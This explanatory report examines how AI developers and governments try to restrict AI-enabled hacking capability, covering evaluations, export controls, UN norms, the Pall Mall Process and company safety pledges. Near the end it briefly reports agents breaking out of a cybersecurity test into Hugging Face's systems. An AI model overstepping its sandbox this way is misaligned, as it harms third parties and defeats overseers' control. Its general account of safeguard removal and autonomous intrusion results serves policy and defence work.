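# How AI developers and governments coordinate to restrict AI-enabled cyberattack capabilities

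## What AI adds to hacking and how it can be restricted

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, can now do much of the work of a computer break-in. They can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry out many steps of an intrusion on their own. Security researchers call these skills AI cyber capability. The same skills can help a software maker repair a product or a criminal break into it. Governments have therefore tried to keep the dangerous part of this capability from attackers, as have developers, the companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Moonshot. Their measures include public pledges, limited releases, government tests, an American export order, European law and talks between Washington and Beijing. Most of these are much less effective when only one company or country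 adopts them, so restricting the capability depends on coordination as much as on technology.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that they could use. The most prized kind is a zero-day, a flaw the maker has no fix for yet, usually because they don't know it exists. The attacker then needs an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw to cause a breach. To get in, they run the exploit against a real machine or log in with a stolen password. The first machine is seldom the target, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions until they reach the files or controls they want.

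AI models can now find software flaws at a level few humans reach. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw went undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed anyone who could connect to a machine to crash it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

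Mythos Preview also wrote exploits. It chained together several flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. By November, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, produced them for 166 with the same research setup.

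The best evidence on movement through a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results for two kinds of test. In short exercises, a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025. The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

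AISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Defending agents can lower the success rate of AI-enabled attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders in simulated networks. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time when unopposed and 0–55% of the time against defending agents. The strongest attacker tested was Opus 4.6, so the size of the effect against a Mythos-class model is unknown.

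AISI's tests have since become harder, and models have kept passing them. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network that the first version had failed to complete. The post also tracked the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the newest models exceeded both trends.

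On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its predecessors and, unlike "The Last Ones", no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of about $168. Geo News reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a solution until the following year.

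Zero Energy still had only automated controls, with no security team watching. A setup error also gave the models a foothold inside the network, so the test shows more about moving through a network than about breaking in. Laboratory evidence is therefore thinnest for the break-in stage, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real outside systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

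### One request, two purposes

AI cyber capability is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, and it is often impossible to tell from a request which one the user intends. In December 2025 the makers of React, a toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in one of its components that let outsiders run their own code on a server. A company that has installed the fix can check it most reliably by attacking its own test server with a working exploit. A criminal looking for companies that have not installed the fix needs the same exploit. Both can send a chatbot the same request to write and document a proof of concept for the flaw.

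OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how its models responded to the same requests from users with different levels of access. When an ordinary user asked for an exploit, GPT-5.5 flagged the request as a possible risk, or declined and offered harmless substitutes such as a version scanner. For a defender whom OpenAI had vetted, it wrote the exploit, built a vulnerable practice server and ran the exploit against it. A second request was to run the exploit against a live address on the internet. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the vetted defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group who do authorised break-in testing, built a tool for it.

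OpenAI added that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. So the model available to the general public already had the ability to write the exploit. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with attacks, kept the public from using that ability. They included trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

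Refusing everyone would deny defenders a useful tool, although it would be simpler than vetting users. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own research platform and found a cloud setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on the Linux kernel project, which had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Each patch closes a hole that an attacker with a similar model could have found. But defenders are slower to act on what they find because, unlike attackers, they need permission to change a system and have to keep it running while they do.

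### Where capability can be restricted

Between the training of a model and its use in an attack there are six points at which somebody can hold the capability back.

| Point | What the restriction consists of | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving attack code and descriptions of exploits out of the material the model learns from | The developer |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and banning of accounts | The developer, for as long as it runs the model itself |
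| Choice of users | Restricted release: access for approved users only | The developer, sometimes under government pressure |
| Release of weights | Keeping the model's trained parameters private | The developer, until it publishes them |
| Export | A legal requirement to get a licence before giving the technology to foreign countries or persons | The government of the developer's country |
| Research topics | Stopping or narrowing work on a dangerous subject, such as breaking encryption | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |

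Training data is the earliest of the six and probably the bluntest. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer who removes hacking manuals from the data removes only some of the skill, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it also understands a good deal about how to break it.

At present, developers restrict AI-enabled hacking mainly through safeguards and by choosing who can use their models. They commonly tie these measures to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its top level, "Critical". It then launched the model with tighter limits on high-risk security help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted more, as Thesis9 recounted. AISI had switched these protections off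 for the Zero Energy test, so the test measured what the model can do but not what a member of the public could get from it. An approved-user list is also not enough by itself. In November, the NCSC warned that attackers in Britain were getting their AI from "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Such resellers pass on access to a developer's model without the developer's consent.

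Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine where no developer can monitor it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. This short gap limits how long other restrictions can be effective.

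Developers thus hold most of the six controls, and only export control belongs entirely to governments. Governments influence the others through law, persuasion and information. Some of that information comes from pre-release testing, the evaluation of a model before the public can use it. AISI does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's contact point for it. Governments also get information from incident notification, in which a developer tells another company or a government that an AI system has caused or enabled a breach. The European Union's cybersecurity agency is ENISA.

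These controls reach a large share of attackers because most attackers need a model built by someone else. In an assessment covering the years to 2027, the NCSC judged that only "highly capable state actors" have the resources to build their own offensive models and that everyone else will use ready-made ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

### Why one actor's restraint may not suffice

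Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. The Decoder reported that in AISI's comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the test "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Some sceptics took the similar scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines that argument. The scores support at least as strongly the view that withholding a dangerous model may delay public access to its capabilities only until the developer's nearest rival catches up. However, GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not give the public everything Anthropic was withholding.

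National borders also weaken restraint. A criminal in one country can rent a model hosted in another to attack a hospital in a third, and rules that bind developers in the host country don't cover models developed in a fourth. States also routinely break into foreign networks themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both collects signals intelligence and sets protections for national security systems, so it has reasons to keep a newly found flaw secret and to get it fixed. Anthropic disclosed that it had discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A rival government that reads this has little reason to restrain its own developers.

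This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentives. Developers A and B have equally capable models, and each can either hold its model, giving access only to approved defenders, or release it to everyone. If only one releases, it gains 5 in new business and the other loses 2 as customers leave. If both release, they share the market and gain 1 each. Releasing either model gives attackers the capability, and each developer loses 3 from the resulting attacks through lawsuits, lost trust and damage to its own systems. A second release adds no further harm because the models are equally capable.

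| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 2 |
| **A releases** | A 2, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

If B holds, A gets 0 by holding and 2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −5 by holding and −2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If anything, the figure of 3 overstates the harm to developers, because hospitals, banks and public agencies bear most of the damage from real attacks. Developers that bear less of the harm have even more reason to release.

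A pledge to hold doesn't by itself change the payoffs in the table, so both developers break it. A pledge can work where the attacks do more harm to the developers. If that harm is 6 each instead of 3, releasing alone brings −1, which is worse than the 0 from holding together, but holding alone brings −8, which is worse than the −5 from both releasing. Each developer then wants to do whatever the other does, and a believable pledge can settle whether both hold or both release. B's pledge is believable enough for A to hold only if A thinks B is more than 75% likely to keep it. Outside testing or inspection can raise A's confidence, but having more rivals lowers it. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four do is about 66%, so A releases.

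A penalty works on the original table if it is large enough and applies to everyone. With a fine of 4 per release, a lone releaser ends at −2 and two releasers end at −6 each, so holding is better whatever the other does. With a fine of 1, a lone releaser still gains 1, and the dilemma remains. If the fine of 4 applies to A but not to B, because B is in another country, B releases, A holds and ends at −5, and attackers get the capability anyway.

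A developer that is ahead of its rivals can have reason to give defenders a head start without any agreement. Suppose developer A's model is ready four months before developer B's, and B will release as soon as it can. If A releases at once, it earns 1.5 from four months alone on the market and 1 from the shared market afterwards, but loses 3 to attacks, for a total of −0.5. If A instead spends the four months letting defenders find and repair flaws, it earns 1 from the shared market and loses only 1 to attacks, for a total of 0, so waiting is in its own interest. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. Waiting is better for A only if defenders repair enough flaws. If A would still lose 2 to attacks, its total from waiting would be −1, and it would do better to release at once.

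## Earlier agreements between states on hacking tools

States began writing rules for hacking tools long before AI models were good at hacking. In 2013, a group of states added some of these tools to an export-control list. In 2015, UN experts agreed on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and in 2024 Britain and France started a process to restrain the commercial spyware trade. All three efforts leave enforcement to national governments, so none creates a penalty that applies to every competitor at once.

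### Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting states (41 in 2013) that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. As Just Security explained, members also share information about sales and consult each other on licences they have refused. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

Wassenaar's members agreed to add spyware to their control lists in December 2013 because of the Arab Spring. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts how the uprisings revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Campaigners sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya and pressed the British government to restrict such exports. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*,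 the controls were intended for firms such as Germany's FinFisher and Italy's HackingTeam, which made spyware for governments.

The controls define intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. As the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) set out in a proposed rule, the controls cover systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the software for developing those systems. They also cover the technology, meaning the technical know-how, for developing intrusion software. They do not cover intrusion software itself, so they apply to the console a police force uses to install and run spyware on a dissident's phone, but not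 to the spyware.

Security researchers objected mainly to the control on know-how. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually writes an exploit to prove it is real, and an exploit that gets past a device's protections fits the definition of intrusion software. Explaining the exploit to the software's maker then means passing on know-how for developing intrusion software. If the maker is abroad, the researcher might need a licence to report the flaw, and the flaw would stay unfixed while they waited. The controls also risked covering ordinary products. Just Security noted how hard it would be to write a regulation that covered FinFisher's products but not vulnerability information or auto-updaters, the programs that install new versions of software.

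The rule that the United States proposed in May 2015 drew a "deluge" of comments, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), many of them warning that it would chill research by people who find flaws in order to get them fixed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports that by late July, Commerce Department officials were saying they would redraft it. The United States did not put a version of the controls into force until 2022.

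Wassenaar's members amended the text in December 2017. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, reported that the changes removed restrictions on reporting vulnerabilities and taking down botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. An American participant in the talks, writing in The Hill, described the exemptions as covering vulnerability disclosure and "cyber incident response". Researchers could now discuss a flaw with whoever was responsible for fixing it, and responders could exchange technical details of an attack, without a licence to share that information. The amendment kept the broad definition of intrusion software but exempted exchanges of information made for these purposes.

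There is little evidence on whether the controls reduced the spyware trade, but they did allow Munich prosecutors to charge four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The market remained large, though nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, mapped 435 entities across 42 countries. Neither Israel, home of some of the best-known spyware firms, nor China is a member of the Arrangement.

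The problem of definition is worse for AI. Nobody designs a frontier model specially to defeat a computer's protections, so a definition based on the designer's purpose would miss it, while one based on what the software can do would cover every good coding model. Regulators now have two options they lacked in 2013. Testers can score models on a fixed set of attacks and set a cutoff score, although any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary. A government can also skip the definition and name the product, as the United States later did in its export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

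The 2017 exemptions look more useful as a precedent because they depend on the recipient and the purpose, which a developer also considers when deciding which defenders may use its security model. The analogy is limited, though, because a researcher's report to a software maker covers one flaw and goes to one recipient, while someone with an approved account can produce exploits for any number of products for as long as the account stays open.

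### The UN norms and the new permanent forum

At the UN, states tried to regulate conduct more than tools. A group of government experts drew up eleven voluntary norms in a UN (2015) report, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Five of the norms concern attacks on critical infrastructure or the handling of vulnerabilities. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2021) reprints norms (h), (i) and (j).

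- **Norm (f):** a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its operation.
- **Norm (g):** a state should protect its own critical infrastructure.
- **Norm (h):** a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from its own territory.
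- **Norm (i):** states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques, and take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound.
- **Norm (j):** states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on remedies.

This wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A state that breaks into a water company's network and then waits has not obviously damaged or impaired anything, so norm (f) may not cover preparing for an attack. Norm (j) commits governments to encouraging others to report vulnerabilities, but it does not plainly require an intelligence agency to report the ones it has found itself.

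No UN body decides whether a state has complied. In 2020 a group of states proposed a questionnaire in which each state would describe its own efforts. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published it as the *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations General Assembly Resolution 70/237* (2020). The answers can show that a country has an emergency response team or a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, but not whether it has broken into its neighbour's power grid. States rely on public accusations to establish such intrusions, usually based on intelligence they only partly disclose.

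Such accusations suggest that the norms have not stopped much. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an assessment by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, cites an April notice from agencies in ten countries that China-linked hackers were using large networks of compromised devices for attacks. One group that used such networks had broken into American aviation and water systems. The coalition judged that peace and security in cyberspace had worsened over the year. This is weak evidence about the norms, since attacks might have been more frequent or more destructive without them.

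A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the UN's temporary working groups on ICT security. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the Mechanism meets in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference, and decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. It also inherits the eleven norms and a long-running dispute over whether states should carry out the existing rules or negotiate binding ones. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

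Companies and researchers have little access there. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason. This matters more for AI than it did for earlier topics, because developers hold so much of the knowledge about what models can do.

AI is on the forum's agenda as a threat. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, records that delegations said AI automates the discovery of vulnerabilities and lets people with fewer resources carry out attacks. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that spoke about this. Other states wanted to avoid repeating the UN's separate talks on AI governance. Egriselda López, a Salvadoran ambassador, chairs the Mechanism and co-chairs those talks, which might help to connect the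 two.

The Mechanism has also set up two thematic groups, and one of them, under Australia and Egypt, will cover emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. States have discussed AI-enabled hacking at the UN, but they have not agreed on any norm that specifically addresses frontier models. The existing norms still apply to a state that attacks with an AI model, because they cover the state's conduct regardless of the tool it uses. Their one clear advantage over an export list is that new technology doesn't make them obsolete.

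Verification is harder to carry over from these agreements to AI. If a ministry runs a model on its own computers, outsiders have no better evidence than if its staff wrote exploits by hand. When the user depends on a developer's servers, the developer's monitoring can give investigators a record that was not available under the UN norms, although that record belongs to a private company.

### The Pall Mall Process

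Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The phrase covers spyware, vulnerabilities for sale, hackers for hire and related services. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that British intelligence has estimated that about 100 countries have bought such tools or services. The process brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It covers tools on the market but not those that governments develop for themselves.

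*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, April 2025), which is voluntary, was the first detailed product of that process. Supporting governments undertake, among other things, to license exports only to a specific end user for a defined lawful purpose, to explore ways of barring irresponsible sellers from public contracts, and to define a process for deciding what to do with discovered vulnerabilities. The drafters had evidently learned from the Wassenaar dispute, because they warned in the licensing provision that controls should not hinder legitimate security work.

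The Code does not ban buying high-risk spyware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out that the Code also does not require governments to tell a software maker when they buy or use a zero-day in its product.

Twenty-one governments backed the Code at its launch. The United States joined within three weeks, and by October 2025 the UK government listed 27 supporters, including Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Hungary and Greece. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, did not join. Neither did Spain, which Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs called "striking". Paulus defends the choice to start with a small group and a narrow problem, because larger cyber initiatives have gathered many states and achieved little. Drafting the Code also led some governments to debate their own use of such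 tools for the first time.

In November 2026 the process added guidelines for companies. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reported that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference that 43 countries attended. At least 13 of the Code's 27 supporters did not endorse them, and it is unclear why. The guidelines call on companies to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. They set no penalty for companies that ignore them. Governments that buy the tools and license their export are supposed to press companies to comply, but some of these governments have their own spyware industries to protect.

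Campaigners had wanted the guidelines to go further. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said that civil society had asked for mandatory "technical kill switches", which would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, said that countries were taking steps at home but had no clear way to track or report them.

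The available evidence on the Code's results is discouraging. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites a Ukrainian study that found little sign of any signatory changing how it handles intrusion tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. That alone does not breach the Code, which permits a lawful trade. Abuse has also continued. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade that year with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Serbia has not signed the Code. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reported in December that prosecutors in Poland, a signatory, had charged nine people in a surveillance investigation. No public information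 links those charges to the Code.

Any code can do less if it leaves out the main sellers, but inviting them is also risky. The Record reported that NSO Group had begun to engage with the process by April 2025, and critics fear that such firms could use it to repair their reputations and soften sanctions. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions. This protects the reputation of the process but excludes the companies most in need of restraint.

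Frontier AI has far fewer sellers than spyware. A handful of companies train the most capable models, governments know who they are, and several already restrict their security models, so an agreement would not need to cover 435 entities in dozens of countries. A developer that hosts its model can also close an account, which gives it the kill switch that Access Now asked for. The Code has no provision on general-purpose models and mentions AI only as a technology likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor, although AI was a main topic at the November conference.

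When there are few sellers, each state outside these agreements also matters more. China, where Moonshot is based, has neither joined Wassenaar nor signed the Code. A code for buyers and sellers also becomes less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, because there is no longer a sale to license.

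## Company pledges in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies that train frontier models promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set limits on the risk their best models could pose, and would hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. In September 2026, six such companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Companies have kept parts of the Seoul pledge, and California has since turned some of it into law, even though neither pledge carries a penalty and companies can profit from matching their rivals' releases.

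### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original signatories. Nine were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai, both Chinese, joined in February 2025 along with Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to 20. Moonshot is not on the list.

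The text has eight clauses, and nearly all of them leave an important decision to the company.

| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Whether to take account of outside testers' results |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie |
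| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights | Which measures to use |
| IV | To develop and release a model only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | Whether the remaining risk is below them |
| V | To keep improving its methods for clauses I to IV | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the task | How much is sufficient |
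| VII | To publish how it carries out the clauses above, and share more sensitive detail with trusted parties such as its home government | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models and its compliance | Whether they play any part |

Only clause IV could keep a dangerous model off the market. In the extreme case, the signatories promise not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments limit the risk that remains after safeguards but don't limit the model's capabilities. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to let unskilled criminals shut down hospitals, and then trains a model that could do so. If the company adds refusals, account monitoring and customer checks, and judges that criminals could then get little help from the model, clause IV allows the release, even though the model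 keeps all its hacking skill.

An open-weight release should face a stricter test under the same clauses. Clause I calls for companies to consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, and companies can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

The signatories also reserved the right to revise their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company whose model passes a threshold can therefore raise the threshold, explain why, and still comply with the text.

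The Seoul commitments do not mention AI-enabled hacking. They refer to cybersecurity only as something companies should invest in to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights. Ministers at the summit planned to develop shared risk thresholds for their countries, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists as examples models that help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. This left each company to decide whether hacking was a severe risk.

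### How developers wrote cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, reports that every member has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum also acknowledges that cyber thresholds are hard to set, partly because companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders. Far more people have a legitimate use for a working exploit than for instructions to make a nerve agent.

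The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

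OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well for a model rated Critical. The 2025 text also committed OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 after rating them Critical, so the rating now affects who may use which abilities but does not prevent release.

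Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact attacks could cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching the level triggers stronger protection of the model's weights and, before general release, an internal review of the company's argument that its safeguards are adequate. Because the definition depends on expected harm, two honest assessors could easily disagree about the same model. OpenAI's definition is easier to test, although people will also disagree about which targets are reasonably well protected.

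Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The capability table in the version that took effect in July has four rows. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers automated research. Anthropic deals with hacking in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and several other risks.

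Anthropic published that framework under SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law makes part of the Seoul pledge compulsory for the companies it covers. They must also follow what they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is probably too small to change a large developer's decision about a valuable model.

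Anthropic therefore seems to have withheld Mythos Preview in April even though no threshold in its scaling policy required it to. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. A company can be more cautious than its thresholds require, but outsiders then have no rule for predicting what it will do with the next model.

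### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also explained why it no longer makes a promise as firm as clause IV. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It rewrote the policy that month because of what it called a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

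Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what competitors do. It aims to follow its recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to delay development and release if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. But "highly capable" refers to automating AI research, so a lead in hacking alone would not trigger this promise.

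Clause IV makes no exception for what competitors do. One can read Anthropic's rewrite as a retreat from its Seoul pledge, or as a change of approach that the Seoul text allows because Anthropic published its reasons. The second reading is defensible, which shows that the text rules out little.

A conditional promise may still be more believable than an absolute one if each developer would rather hold back when the others do.

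Anthropic's policy at least makes it harder for the company to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. It also needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These requirements apply to the risks covered in Anthropic's regular risk reports, which don't have to include hacking.

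Any threshold also works only if the company knows what its model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the incident showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. A developer that makes this mistake can follow its framework exactly and still apply too few safeguards.

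### Scoring the companies

The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, none of them Chinese. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 documents on every criterion would have scored 52%.

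Nearly all the companies failed to specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development. This matters for clauses II and IV, because nobody can check a promise to stop if the company has not said when it would stop. The low totals call for more caution because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company kept 35% of its promises. The study also graded only what companies wrote and did not assess their conduct.

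Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

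Weak protection of weights would undermine every other restriction on hacking, since a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards. But companies have good reason not to describe their defences publicly, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy more than neglect. An outside auditor with access to the company could check whether its defences are weak or only undisclosed, which is one argument for the audits in the 2026 accord.

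### Later summits

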